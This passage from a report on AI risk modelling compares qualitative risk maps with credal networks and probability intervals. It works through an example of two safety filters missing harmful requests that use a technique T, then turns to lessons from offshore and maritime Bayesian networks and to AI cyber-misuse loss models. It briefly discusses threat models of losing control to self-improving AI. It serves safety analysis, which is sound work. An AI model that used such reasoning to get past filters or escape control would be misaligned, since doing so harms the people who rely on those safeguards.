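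The models themselves provide some evidence for these claims. Readers can see the contradiction in ASI-PATH's account of containment without any probabilities, and they can also see that MTAIR uses fast progress in both halves of its final condition. The "AND/OR?" gates identify whether one safety measure is enough as a research question, and answering it would matter more than most refinements to the numbers. *AMTAIR* reports that researchers began to use its outlines for qualitative analysis without adding probabilities, though the chapter gives no details.

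A map without numbers is much less useful for setting priorities. In ASI-PATH, 30 arrows run from support for safety research to different ways that attempts at safe goals might fail. The arrows all look equally important, although Barrett and Baum expect some to be much weaker than others. Someone deciding whether to fund review boards or safety research would need at least a rough idea of how much each arrow matters.

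The more fundamental objection is that a map's structure reflects the views of the people who drew it. ASI-PATH includes only catastrophes that follow from self-improvement, so someone who expects a gradual loss of control has no branch to assign a probability to. Barrett and Baum also assume, for the purposes of the model, that losing control of the future is not in itself catastrophic, while Carlsmith thinks a permanent, unintended loss of power would almost certainly be catastrophic. The same future could count as safe in one model and as a disaster in the other. Carlsmith also warns that the people he discusses these questions with most are mainly people who already worry about them.

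MTAIR's team tried to meet this objection by including disputed claims as nodes, so that a sceptic could set a claim's probability to zero. This works for disputes about whether a listed claim is true, but it does not help someone who thinks the list itself is wrong. The team concedes that its section on failures is more black-and-white than it would like. The section leaves out recovery from a temporary loss of control, and worlds that contain both aligned and misaligned systems. Both omissions remove ways things might turn out well. ASI-PATH freely uses "other" branches, which at least leave room for unforeseen possibilities, but nobody can say much about what belongs in them.

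Adding numbers would not fix these problems, because a quantified model has the same structure, and a precise total can distract readers from it. Jackson and colleagues also warn that structural choices are difficult to revisit and that the results of differently structured models are hard to compare. These are good reasons to circulate a map for criticism before anyone spends hundreds of hours on its probabilities, and to ask sceptics to draw their own maps instead of commenting on a finished one.

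The disagreement between experts and superforecasters is another reason to compare structures. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* notes that the two groups still disagreed about the danger from AI after discussing it, although they agreed on many quantitative predictions about AI's future. If they would give similar answers for many of the nodes, collecting more of those answers is unlikely to explain why their conclusions differ. If each group drew its own map, comparing the two might show which steps the experts consider likely and the superforecasters doubt, or which routes to safety appear on only one map.

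## The case for probability intervals instead of single numbers

Carlsmith's probabilities for his six premises give a 5% risk of catastrophe, but his low and high estimates give a range of about 1% to 40%. Some analysts consider the range more honest. They argue that giving a single probability overstates what anyone knows about harms that have never happened, and that a model should carry the range through every step of the calculation.

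*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates the point with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The probability of rolling a star is at least 1/6, because one side certainly has a star, and at most 4/6, because all three unseen sides might have one too. Someone who answers 1/3 has assumed that the unseen sides resemble the seen ones. Lohn calls the lower figure "belief" and the higher one "plausibility". The gap between them is due to ignorance, which you could remove by looking at the other three sides, although the roll would still be random.

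Lohn proposes asking AI experts for three numbers that add up to 1: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. In one study, a group worried about AI put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 25%. That 25% could stand for 0.25, 0.75 and 0, or for 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. An expert with the second set has almost no evidence either way. Both sets give 25% if we compare only the evidence for and against, but splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would turn the second into about 50%.

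The sceptics in the same study gave 0.1%, which is 250 times lower. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that nobody can settle such disputes, because there are no comparable past events and no reliable theory. Track records don't help much. Suppose one forecaster is perfect and another is just as good except that they never give a probability below 1%. With a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart with confidence. The essay concludes that governments should not base policy on these numbers. Advocates of intervals would keep the numbers and show how uncertain they are, but an expert's lower and upper limits are also judgements, and just as hard to check.

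### Credal sets and credal networks

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) defines a credal set as a closed, convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. For a yes-or-no variable, the set is an interval of probabilities. An event's lower probability is the lowest probability it has under any distribution in the set, and its upper probability is the highest.

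*Thirty years of credal networks* (Mauá and Cozman, 2020) gives an example from American intelligence. A report said that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 was "a serious possibility". Asked for odds, the people who wrote it gave answers ranging from 20/80 to 80/20, so the credal set is the interval from 0.2 to 0.8. Experts can also describe a credal set by comparison, for example by judging victory twice as probable as defeat without putting a number on either.

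A credal network has the same kind of graph as a Bayesian network, but each row of its tables contains a credal set instead of a single distribution. Much of the underlying theory comes from Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. Cozman developed a full theory of the networks in *Credal networks* (2000).

To calculate with a credal network, the analyst picks an extreme point from each local set, which for a yes-or-no variable means one end of the interval. The result is an ordinary Bayesian network. Repeating this for every combination of extreme points produces a finite collection of networks. Their joint distributions, together with all mixtures of them, form the strong extension of the credal network. *Inference with Seperately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (2013) explains that the highest and lowest probabilities of any event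 always occur at extreme points, so an analyst who ran every network in the collection would have the exact bounds.

### The two filters with intervals

The network for filters F and G used single figures for how often attackers use technique T and how often each filter misses. Suppose the developer can defend only these ranges:

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests that use T | 5% | 20% |
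| Each filter misses a request with T | 40% | 70% |
| Each filter misses a request without T | 2% | 8% |

There are five intervals, because each filter has its own two miss rates, so the strong extension comes from 2⁵ = 32 networks. The probability that both filters miss is lowest with every figure at its low end and highest with every figure at its high end:

0.05 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0084

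0.20 × 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.80 × 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.1031

The risk of harm is between 0.8% and 10.3%, compared with the earlier single figure of 3.25%.

Running the model once with all the low figures and once with all the high ones can miss the highest and lowest possible probabilities, because these sometimes come from a mix of low and high figures. If both filters have missed a request, the probability that it used T is lowest, at 57%, when T is rare and the filters are good against T but bad against ordinary requests. The opposite combination gives 99.7%. So even with these wide ranges, a developer who sees a double miss should think T more likely than not.

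Probability intervals can still be wrong if the network is missing an arrow. The ranges in the table imply that each filter misses between 3.9% and 20.4% of all harmful requests. An analyst who left out T and multiplied the two filters' ranges would put the risk between 0.15% and 4.2%, and that upper limit is well below the correct one.

More evidence can narrow the range considerably. If tests establish that each filter misses exactly 10% of harmful requests overall, many combinations in the table become impossible. For example, the filters can't both be at their worst while T is at its most common. The range for a double miss shrinks to 1.6% to 5.8%. But this constraint links several rows of the tables, so the analyst can no longer find the bounds by choosing an endpoint of each interval separately.

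### Why exact calculation is harder

Thirty-two networks are easy to run, but the number grows very quickly. *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* (2012) describes a small network with 4¹⁸, or about 69 billion, combinations. Three variables are enough to reach this number if two are parents of the third, each variable has four states, and each credal set has four extreme points. Each parent has one credal set, and the child has one for each of the 16 pairs of parent states, for a total of 18.

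Algorithms can avoid trying every combination of tables, but a credal network is still harder to solve than an ordinary Bayesian network. Both require adding up the probabilities of many scenarios, and a credal network also requires a search for the tables that give the highest or lowest possible answer.

The speed of exact calculation depends heavily on the shape of the graph. A polytree has at most one route between any two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. In a Bayesian network of this shape, exact calculation is fast if no variable has many parents. In a credal network of this shape, a method called 2U makes it fast if every variable also has only two states. But *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2013) proved that three states per variable make the problem NP-hard even in a simple tree. No known method for NP-hard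 problems is guaranteed to have a running time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

This is a problem for risk models, because a common cause of two safeguards against the same harm is connected to that harm by two paths. In the filter example, T leads to harm through both F and G, so the network is not a polytree and the 2U method does not apply. Adding a "degraded" state for a filter would also rule out 2U, which requires binary variables.

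Mauá and Cozman describe faster approximate methods. One adjusts the tables of a single variable at a time and keeps any change that moves the answer towards the bound. This search can stop too early, which would make the worst case look better than it is. Other methods give a range that is certain to contain the true one but may be too wide. For a safety decision, a range that is too wide is usually easier to accept than an understated worst case.

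### Choosing between options with overlapping ranges

Suppose the developer can buy a measure that halves G's misses on requests that use T. This lowers the range for a double miss from 0.8–10.3% to 0.4–5.4%. The two ranges overlap, so it might seem unclear whether the measure helps. But the overlap comes from comparing the measure in a world where T is common with no measure in a world where T is rare. Whatever the true figures are, they are the same with and without the measure, which therefore reduces the risk by

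½ × P(T) × P(F misses | T) × P(G misses | T)

The measure reduces the risk in all 32 networks, by between 0.4 and 4.9 percentage points. Analysts should therefore calculate the range of the difference between two options as well as the range for each option.

If a harm costs 100 units, the measure saves between 0.4 and 4.9 units per harmful request. Whether to buy it depends on the price and on the decision rule. Mauá and Cozman describe several:

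- **Interval dominance** rejects an option only if its best case is worse than another option's worst case.
- **Maximality** rejects an option if some other option is better under every distribution in the credal set.
- **E-admissibility** keeps an option only if it is the best one under at least one distribution.
- **Maximin** picks the option with the best worst case.

For the filter example, three of these rules give the following advice:

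| Price per harmful request | Interval dominance | Maximality | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 units | no decision | buy | buy |
| 2 units | no decision | no decision | buy |
| 6 units | no decision | don't buy | don't buy |

Interval dominance never yields a decision here because it doesn't account for both options facing the same attackers. Maximality accounts for this and yields a decision whenever the price is outside the range of possible savings.

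E-admissibility and maximality agree when there are only two options, but they can differ when there are more. Suppose the full measure costs 2 units, and the developer could also apply it to half of all requests for 1.1 units. At half the price, this compromise would be midway between buying the full measure and doing nothing, because it provides half the saving. The extra 0.1 makes it slightly worse than midway, so it is never the best option and E-admissibility rejects it. Maximality keeps it because it beats the full measure when T is rare and beats doing nothing when T is common.

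Maximin always gives an answer, but that answer depends only on the worst case. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that which end of a range to use depends on how cautious one wants to be. Using the upper end deliberately overestimates the risk, while using the lower end avoids regulation that may be unnecessary. If a regulator allowed a double-miss rate of at most 5%, the developer with the new measure would fail at the upper end, 5.4%, and pass easily at the lower end.

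An analyst can also test how far to trust a decision without asking experts for intervals, by starting with an ordinary network and widening its numbers until the best option changes. With the single figures, the measure saves about 1.5 units. At a price of 0.3, buying it is the better choice as long as P(T) and both filters' miss rates under T are each no more than 41% below their estimates. At a price of 1, the margin is only 12%.

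### Oil tanks, reactors and AI

Morais, Estrada-Lugo and colleagues applied the method to offshore oil storage in *Robust data-driven human reliability analysis using credal networks* (2021). Crews must sometimes release gas from a storage tank to keep it from bursting. In unfavourable wind, the gas can set off an emergency shutdown or catch fire.

Morais and colleagues used a database of 238 industrial accidents to estimate how often crews make mistakes. Many combinations of conditions never appeared in it. For example, the node for failure to predict lightning had four contributing factors, which gave 16 combinations, and five of these had no records. The researchers entered the interval from 0 to 1 for each of the five, meaning complete ignorance. The overall probability of this error was still between 3.4% and 4.2%, because the five combinations were rare. Complete ignorance about an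 unlikely situation may therefore add little uncertainty to the final estimate.

The ranges for the consequences were much wider. The probability of a shutdown ranged from 0.006% to 13.4%, a more than 2,000-fold difference, and the probability of fire ranged from 0.8 to 5.7 in ten million. Despite these wide ranges, burning droplets from the gas flare stood out as a cause of fire. If they fell, the probability of fire was at least 50 times the highest overall estimate, and its range did not overlap with that of any other factor. The calculations took an average of 3.2 hours per node on a powerful computer.

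Some of the intervals are too narrow. The network gives fire a probability of exactly zero if the crew fails to suspend work that produces sparks, which makes no sense. This is probably because Morais and colleagues used intervals only for combinations with no records. A combination that occurred once, without a fire, would get a fire probability of zero.

The imprecise Dirichlet model, which Mauá and Cozman describe as a popular way to build credal sets from data, avoids this. If an event occurred k times in n trials, the interval runs from k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s), where s is a number the analyst chooses, often 1 or 2. With s = 2, the interval is 0 to 100% when there are no records, 0 to 67% after one record without a fire, and 0 to 2% after 100 such records.

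Morais and colleagues also need a rule for ranking causes by their intervals. They say they use interval dominance, but they often choose the cause with the highest upper limit. Ranked by upper limit, a mistake in checking the tank pressure is the most important of six earlier errors that could lead the crew to operate the valve wrongly. Interval dominance, as Mauá and Cozman define it, would eliminate only one of the six.

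Other engineers have used related methods. *Robust vulnerability analysis of nuclear facilities subject to external hazards* (2017) uses a network that accepts intervals to examine how extreme weather could affect the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. In *A risk assessment of a gas pressure reduction station system*, Rafiee, Shishebori and Patelli (2024) used a credal network for a plant where data were scarce. Mauá and Cozman also list applications to landslides, banking and military decisions.

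Nobody appears to have published a credal network for a pathway to harm from AI. Lohn's proposal is the closest, but it applies to experts' overall estimates of catastrophe, not to the steps leading to it. Lohn also warns that belief and plausibility are not always bounds on a probability, especially after an analyst combines the judgments of experts who contradict each other. Some AI research uses the same mathematics for other purposes. For example, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses sets of probability models to build agents that plan for the worst case.

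### Using a distribution instead of an interval

The main alternative to intervals is second-order probability, a probability distribution over what the right probability might be. Pilditch's model of misaligned AI uses this approach, as do the networks for AI-enabled cyber attacks, which fit their distributions to experts' answers. Touzet and colleagues consider Bayesian updating the natural framework for AI risk, because estimates can change as evaluators learn more about a model. For high-stakes decisions they recommend aiming for a family of risk curves, which show how likely each level of harm is and how confident the analysts are in those estimates.

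A distribution contains more information than an interval. For the filters, suppose every value within each range is equally likely and the five quantities are independent. The average risk of a double miss is then 4.0%, and values near 10.3% are very unlikely, because several quantities would have to be near their upper limits at once. The measure saves 1.89 units on average, so the developer should buy it at any price below that, whereas maximality does not determine the choice for prices between 0.4 and 4.9.

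Advocates of intervals reply that the extra information may be invented. An analyst who treats every value of P(T) from 5% to 20% as equally likely puts two-thirds of the probability above 10%. Another could just as reasonably consider the ranges 5–10% and 10–20% equally likely, since each is a doubling. If the second analyst also spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale within each range, the average saving falls to 1.64 units. At a price of 1.75 units, the first analyst would buy the measure and the second wouldn't, although neither has evidence for the distribution they chose.

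The assumption of independence matters too. If the five quantities are independent, the chance that P(T) and both filters' miss rates under T are all in the top tenth of their ranges is one in a thousand. But if the developer has underestimated attackers in general, its estimates of all three could be too low for the same reason. If the three always rose and fell together, the chance would be one in ten. An analyst who uses distributions can model this dependence, but must estimate its strength.

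People also disagree about how to summarise a distribution. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates put distributions on the inputs to a forecast of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. The best estimate was 1.6%, and Bates thought the true risk was more likely than not below 3%. Bates favours geometric averages, arguing that ordinary averages mislead when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. But if the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, the ordinary average is 50%, which is the right figure for a bet on whether the catastrophe happens. The geometric average is about 10%, and the same method also gives about 10% for the chance of no catastrophe, although the two chances should add up to 100%.

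For most decisions, a sensible compromise is to calculate with distributions and then check whether other plausible distribution shapes would change the decision. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends that assessors also describe the knowledge behind their estimates and how strong it is. That would let readers tell a distribution based on thousands of tests from one based on a guess.

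### When the interval is too wide

A common objection to intervals is that those reflecting the real uncertainty about AI would often be too wide to be useful. Morais and colleagues accept that a result of 0 to 1 cannot support a decision, and suggest collecting more data or applying a penalty. Their shutdown estimate has nearly the same problem, because a manager could not plan for a probability anywhere between 0.006% and 13.4%.

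Sometimes more data won't narrow the interval. If a credal set includes every possible prior distribution, some of those priors give a single answer probability 1, and no test result can change them, so the interval stays as wide as it started. The imprecise Dirichlet model avoids this by limiting the set of priors, but the analyst has to choose the limit.

A wide interval can still show which uncertainty to reduce first. In the filter example, the developer could pay to learn one of the quantities exactly. If it turned out to match the single figure used earlier, the range for a double miss would change as follows:

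| What the developer learns | Range for a double miss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8% to 10.3% |
| T is in 10% of harmful requests | 1.6% to 5.5% |
| Each filter misses 55% of requests with T | 1.6% to 6.6% |
| Each filter misses 5% of requests without T | 1.0% to 10.0% |

The developer should therefore first find out how common T is. Testing the filters on ordinary harmful requests, which may be the easiest test to run, would hardly narrow the range.

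Intervals are less helpful when people disagree about the graph itself. Jackson and colleagues note that both the structure of AI catastrophe scenarios and the numbers in them are contested. A credal network normally has one graph, so if an analyst leaves out a route to harm, the bounds won't account for it. Researchers have tried using sets of graphs, but Mauá and Cozman report that there is no consensus on how to do it.

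## What offshore, chemical and maritime safety have learned from Bayesian networks

In their January paper on cyber threats, Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks partly because analysts have applied them successfully in other fields of risk management. Analysts in the chemical, offshore and shipping industries have used them long enough to test that claim. They have shown that networks are workable and can include causes that a plain fault tree leaves out. There is much less evidence that networks forecast accidents better than trees or have led anyone to a better decision.

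### Chemical plants

*Safety analysis in process facilities*, published by Khakzad, Khan and Amyotte in 2011, compares fault trees and Bayesian networks most directly. It models the flow of propane into a scrubbing column, which washes impurities out of gas. An automatic valve controls the flow, and an operator can close a manual valve if the automatic one fails. The probability that the automatic side fails is 73.3%, because a fault in any of five components is enough. The probability that the manual side fails, through operator error or a stuck valve, is 37.1%. Control is lost only if both sides fail, so the probability of losing control is 0.733 × 0.371, or 27.2%. The fault tree and the network both gave this figure.

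They also agreed on which four components mattered most. The table combines figures from Khakzad Rostami's thesis, which reprints the paper, with some calculated from them:

| | Probability of failure | Probability of failure, if control was lost | Risk of losing control if this never failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 27.0% | 72.6% | 10.2% |
| Manual valve | 13.9% | 37.5% | 19.8% |
| Automatic valve | 34.0% | 46.5% | 22.1% |
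| Pressure controller | 28.2% | 38.5% | 23.3% |

A manager with either diagram would start with the operator.

The paper does claim one advantage for the network, but its own figures contradict the claim. The tree's most important minimal cut set contains failures of the automatic valve and the operator. According to the paper, the network's most probable explanation of a failure also includes failure of the manual valve, which would give the manager a third thing to fix. But once the operator has failed, the manual valve doesn't affect the outcome, and it works 86% of the time. An explanation in which it works is therefore about six times as probable as one in which it has also failed.

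The researchers then added an alarm that tells the operator when to close the manual valve, and the risk fell from 27.2% to 11.8%. The drop comes from the numbers they chose for the alarm, not from using a network. They kept the operator's overall failure rate at 27%, but most of those failures now happen when the automatic valve is working and the alarm is rightly silent. When the automatic valve has failed, the operator fails only about 2% of the time. A fault tree that used 2% as the operator's failure rate would give nearly the same risk.

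A more useful addition represents uncertainty about the structure itself. Suppose the analyst isn't sure whether the control signal disappears when either of two components fails or only when both do, and gives the first possibility a 75% probability. After a loss of control, the network raises this to 79%. Barrett and Baum's "AND/OR?" gates for superintelligence could work the same way, although a single failure changes the estimate very little.

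The 2013 bow-tie case can be partly checked against a real accident, a fatal vapour fire in Illinois whose causes investigators established. In Khakzad Rostami's network, the pneumatic control unit, the thermometer and the fan belt stood out. The investigators found a broken fan belt and a fault in the temperature control, but also found that the ventilation was too weak to remove so much vapour even with a sound belt. The network gives inadequate ventilation a probability of 1.5%, which rises only to about 20% once vapour has overflowed. Khakzad Rostami built the network from the investigators' report, so its match with the broken belt was not a prediction.

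The failure rates came from a handbook on offshore equipment, although the tank was in a factory. Updating is meant to replace these generic figures with a plant's own experience, but Khakzad Rostami made up the accident record, so it can't show whether updating would have warned the plant. Halim (2019) went further in a dissertation on offshore safety, using near misses from a particular facility to estimate when its next critical failure might occur. Halim also found that most factors contributing to offshore incidents were getting worse, though design flaws and poor job safety analysis were improving.

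Updating doesn't require a network, either. In another chapter, Khakzad Rostami updated an ordinary bow-tie for the dust explosion at the Imperial Sugar refinery. On the left side, formulas linked component failure rates to measurements such as air velocity and conveyor belt speed. On the right, Bayes' theorem revised each safeguard's failure rate using outcomes recorded over five years of operation. An engineer could use the bow-tie to see how much faster the belt might run before the risk became unacceptable.

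His domino-effect model makes better use of a network's structure. It covers a tank farm where a fire or explosion at one tank can set off others. Each tank has a node, and an arrow runs to a neighbour only if the heat or blast reaching it would be enough to damage it. A tank can also have an accident of its own, which its probability table includes as a leak probability, as in noisy-OR. The network then gives the likely order in which the tanks would fail and the probability that the accident reaches each stage. A fault tree would have to list the routes to each tank separately, and their number grows quickly. However, fire can spread in either direction between two tanks and the network can't contain a loop, so the analyst must first choose where the accident starts.

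### Organisational causes beneath offshore fault trees

Most gas and oil leaks on Norwegian platforms result from manual work, according to *On the development of failure models for hydrocarbon leaks during maintenance work* (Vinnem, 2013). A model limited to equipment would therefore miss most of the risk. Norwegian researchers have spent years trying to add training, time pressure and management to their risk models, mostly by placing these factors underneath fault trees instead of replacing the trees.

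*Operational Risk Analysis* (Haugen, Seljelid and colleagues, 2007) describes the method developed by the Barrier and Operational Risk Analysis project (BORA), which began in 2003. It sorts the causes of leaks between 2001 and 2005 into six types, from worn equipment to mistakes that go unnoticed until the system starts up again. For each cause, a diagram shows the checks that should prevent a leak, and a fault tree shows how each check can fail. Assessors start with industry-average probabilities for the basic events, then adjust them for the platform using a weight for each organisational factor's importance and a score for its condition. The project calls its drawings of these factors "risk influence diagrams", but they contain no decision or value nodes.

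In one case study, the initiating event was a valve left in the wrong position after maintenance. Communication and work practice each received a weight of 5, and time pressure received 4. The weights of all the factors added up to 30. By default, a factor in its worst condition multiplies the average probability by 10, one in average condition by 1, and one in its best condition by 0.1. If time pressure is at its worst and everything else is average, the probability of the mistake therefore rises by a factor of

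4/30 × 10 + 26/30 × 1 = 2.2

Time pressure also had a weight of 4 or 5 for several of the failures that would let the mistake go unnoticed, which makes it a common cause. Suppose that one job in ten is rushed, and that on those jobs the mistake and the failure of two later checks are each 2.2 times as likely. All three then happen together 2.2³ = 10.6 times as often on rushed jobs as on unhurried ones. Across all jobs, the average risk is 0.9 + 0.1 × 10.6 = 1.96 times the risk of an unhurried job. An analyst who averaged each probability before multiplying them would get 1.12³ = 1.40 times, and underestimate the risk by 28%.

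Hybrid causal logic avoids this mistake. *Hybrid Causal Logic Methodology for Risk Assessment*, from the University of Maryland, describes a three-layer model, with an event tree or similar diagram at the top, fault trees beneath it, and Bayesian networks at the bottom. Engineers can keep using trees for equipment while the networks describe people and organisations. One factor in a network can affect several basic events, so the analyst can't calculate the layers separately. The method includes algorithms that solve them together. This shared dependence matters only if the factor's condition is uncertain. If an assessor already knows that a job is rushed, an ordinary tree with adjusted probabilities gives the right answer.

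*On the use of the hybrid causal logic method in offshore risk* (Røed, Mosleh and colleagues, 2009) adapted this approach from aviation to platforms. Its example is a leak caused by a badly fitted flange, the collar that joins two lengths of pipe. The technician checks the work, a second person checks it again, and a leak test follows before the pipe goes back into use. The trees contain nine basic events, and the network links them to factors such as training, procedures and time pressure.

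The size of the probability tables soon became a problem. How well the crew carries out the leak test depends on four factors, and all five variables have six grades, from "a" (excellent) to "f" (unacceptable). The table for that one node has 6⁵, or 7,776, entries. Røed and colleagues replaced them with five judgements. Experts weight the four factors, and here training received 43% of the total. They then judge how strongly the result follows from the factors. If all four factors are excellent, for example, experts might consider an excellent leak test 20 times as likely as an average one. A formula fills in the rest of the table, making a grade less probable the further it is from the grades of its parents:

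P(grade j) is proportional to e^(−R × Zⱼ)

Here Zⱼ is the weighted average distance, in grades, between j and the parents' grades, and R is set from the experts' second judgement. A ratio of 20 over two grades gives an R of 1.5. With this R and all four factors excellent, the test has a 78% chance of being excellent and a 4% chance of being average.

The formula saves a great deal of work, but it rests on some odd assumptions. It gives an excellent result under terrible conditions the same probability as a terrible result under excellent conditions. Røed and colleagues acknowledge that most experts would consider the first less likely, and they suggest a correction that complicates the method. They don't mention that if two equally important factors are at opposite extremes, the formula makes all six grades equally likely, although most people would expect a grade near the middle.

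The adjustment for basic events also limits the probabilities the model can give. In the example, the leak test misses a leak 0.1% of the time on an average platform, and the largest adjustment is a factor of ten either way. So the model can't give a miss rate below 0.01% or above 1%, however good or bad the platform is. If experts underestimate how much worse a badly run platform is than an average one, the network will give the badly run platform too low a miss rate.

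Haugen and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the flange example, considered it inappropriate to spend much time on sophisticated models of dependence between organisational factors when nobody knows how the factors affect one another or there are no data. They kept their treatment of dependence simple and tried the method in case studies with the oil companies ConocoPhillips and Statoil. They concluded that the method was feasible with only a limited increase in work and well suited to comparing safety measures.

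A successor project, Risk_OMT, left open whether a Bayesian network should replace the fault and event trees. *Risk_OMT* (Vatn, 2011) describes two versions. One converts the whole model, including the trees, into a Bayesian network. The other uses a network only for the organisational factors and processes the trees in the ordinary way. *Risk modelling of maintenance work on major process equipment on offshore petroleum* (Vinnem, Bye and colleagues, 2012) describes the project's work on maintenance.

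The clearest case for changing how platforms operate came from counting leaks. In *On the analysis of hydrocarbon leaks in the Norwegian offshore industry*, Vinnem (2012) found that fewer than half of leaks occurred while people were carrying out maintenance or modifications, although the industry had long blamed maintenance workers. Mistakes in preparing for the work were more common. Crews had often done this preparation on the night shift, and Vinnem saw a strong reason to change that. A Bayesian network could have estimated the benefit of moving the preparation to the day shift, but identifying the problem required only sorting good leak records.

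### Collisions and groundings at sea

Maritime analysts often estimate accidents in two steps. They first use traffic patterns to calculate how many ships would collide or run aground if nobody took action. They then multiply that number by the causation probability, the chance that the people on board fail to act in time. Bayesian networks suit the second step because that chance depends on visibility, fatigue, equipment and many other factors.

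Hänninen (2014) reviewed the benefits and problems of Bayesian networks in *Bayesian networks for maritime traffic accident prevention*. The networks can represent complex and uncertain relationships, including ones that aren't causal. Maritime accident data are scarce and sometimes of poor quality, so it helps that analysts can combine them with expert opinion and update the result later. But maritime experts may find it hard to supply the probabilities, and Hänninen calls validation "tricky". She still considers the networks rather well suited to maritime safety if analysts use several sources of data, update their models, represent change over time and include hidden variables for things they can't observe directly.

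Collision predictions are hard to validate because collisions are rare. Suppose a network predicts one collision every ten years in a busy strait, and ten years pass without one. The probability of this is 37% if the prediction is right, 5% if the true rate is three times higher, and 90% if it is ten times lower. The quiet decade is some evidence that the network doesn't greatly underestimate the danger, but it hardly helps to distinguish a correct network from one that overestimates the rate tenfold. By the time there had been enough collisions to judge the prediction, the ships and the traffic would have changed.

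### Tests against later accidents

Most published checks on these models do not compare their forecasts with later accidents. For the propane system and the vapour fire, the researchers confirmed that the network and the tree gave the same probabilities, which the conversion procedure guarantees. BORA's case studies tested whether analysts could carry out the method on a real platform. The flange example used illustrative numbers, so its results could not be meaningfully compared with actual leaks.

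Røed and colleagues argue that their probabilities can't, even in principle, be checked against true values, because they express the analysts' uncertainty. In their view, what matters is that everyone has confidence in the process. They recommend using broad groups of experts instead of a single person. Haugen and colleagues similarly regard the message from a systematic analysis as more important than the numbers.

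This is too pessimistic. Nobody can check a single probability, but with data on enough leaks, anyone can check whether platforms with worse scores have more of them. Suppose that 20 similar platforms average one leak every two years each, and the model predicts twice as many on the ten with the worst scores. Over five years, we would expect about 50 leaks, with about 33 on those ten if the model is right. If the scores were unrelated to leaks, the chance of 33 or more of the 50 being on those ten would be less than 2%. Passing this test wouldn't show that every arrow in the network was right, but a model that failed it shouldn't be used to guide decisions about training or staffing.

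A recent review gives little reason to think that such tests have become common. In *Occupational and Process Risk Assessment Methodologies in Offshore Oil Production*, Kalmanbay, Issatayeva and colleagues (2026) searched one database for work published between 2000 and 2025 and selected 39 studies from 314 results. They found that Bayesian networks dominate the recent studies. They recorded each study's method, setting, type of safety, and main findings or limitations, but had no separate category for whether anyone had compared the model with later accidents.

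In their review, Kalmanbay and colleagues say Bayesian networks handle dependencies and new evidence better than fault trees. But the networks rely on expert judgement when data are scarce, and those that model change over time are difficult to run on a working platform. Most quantitative models still give human error a fixed probability, although BORA showed years ago how to vary it. Kalmanbay and colleagues also note that accident rates haven't fallen as much as expected, which they attribute partly to how companies apply their methods. Companies often treat risk assessment as paperwork for regulators, and the results seldom reach the people who schedule maintenance.

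In one of the practical successes in the review, Reis and colleagues connected a bow-tie diagram for offshore drilling units to live monitoring of each safeguard, so staff could see when one was deteriorating and repair it before it failed. Their study suggests that connecting the diagram to daily work may matter more than which type of diagram is used.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers would find it hard to obtain failure rates the way these industries do. A handbook can list how often a certain type of valve fails because thousands of similar valves have been in service for years. The Norwegian leak records similarly cover the same kinds of work on the same kinds of platforms for several years. An AI developer may replace a model within months and change its filters more often than that, and a filter that keeps its name may share little with last year's version. AI filters also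 face opponents who look for new ways to make them fail, which valves do not.

AI risk assessment has the same difficulty with rare events. A model that has caused no disaster is like the strait with no collisions, except that its record is shorter. The developer can test its Bayesian network much sooner on frequent events, such as missed requests and false alarms. Accurate predictions of these wouldn't validate the network's estimate for a disaster, but inaccurate ones would be a reason to distrust it.

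The most useful lesson is that one organisational cause can weaken several safeguards at once. Before a release, a developer might run its own safety tests, commission an outside review and then open the model to a small group of users. A launch deadline could weaken all three checks, much as time pressure affects the technician, the second check and the leak test. The offshore approach would keep a fault tree for the three checks and put one node for the deadline beneath them. If a rushed release made each check 2.2 times as likely to miss a dangerous fault, the probability of all three missing it would be 10.6 times as high.

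Unlike the offshore researchers, a developer could measure that factor without waiting for accidents, by planting known faults in test versions of a model and counting how many its checks miss under normal and rushed conditions. If a check misses 10% of faults normally and 22% when rushed, testing it on about 140 planted faults under each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

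## What the networks built for AI-enabled cyber attacks show

Analysts have gone further in putting numbers into networks for cyber attacks than for any other AI risk. In December 2025, the risk-management organisation SaferAI published nine models of attacks in which criminals or states use AI. SaferAI describes each one as a Bayesian network, although most of the calculation is multiplication that a tree could do equally well. The models are more interesting as an attempt to turn AI systems' test scores into expected losses. They also show how much the results depend on who supplies the estimates.

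### From a test score to an expected loss

The scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Two of them compare ransomware attacks on small and large companies, and another two compare sabotage of small and large infrastructure facilities. In every scenario, the expected annual loss is

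number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

The team first estimated these factors for attackers who get no real help from AI, mostly using records from the previous two or three years. It then estimated how they would change as AI improved. The increase that comes from attackers having AI is called uplift. With invented figures, the calculation looks like this:

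| | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
| Probability of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.1 million | 1.1 |
| Expected annual loss | $100 million | $264 million | 2.64 |

Four modest increases more than double the loss.

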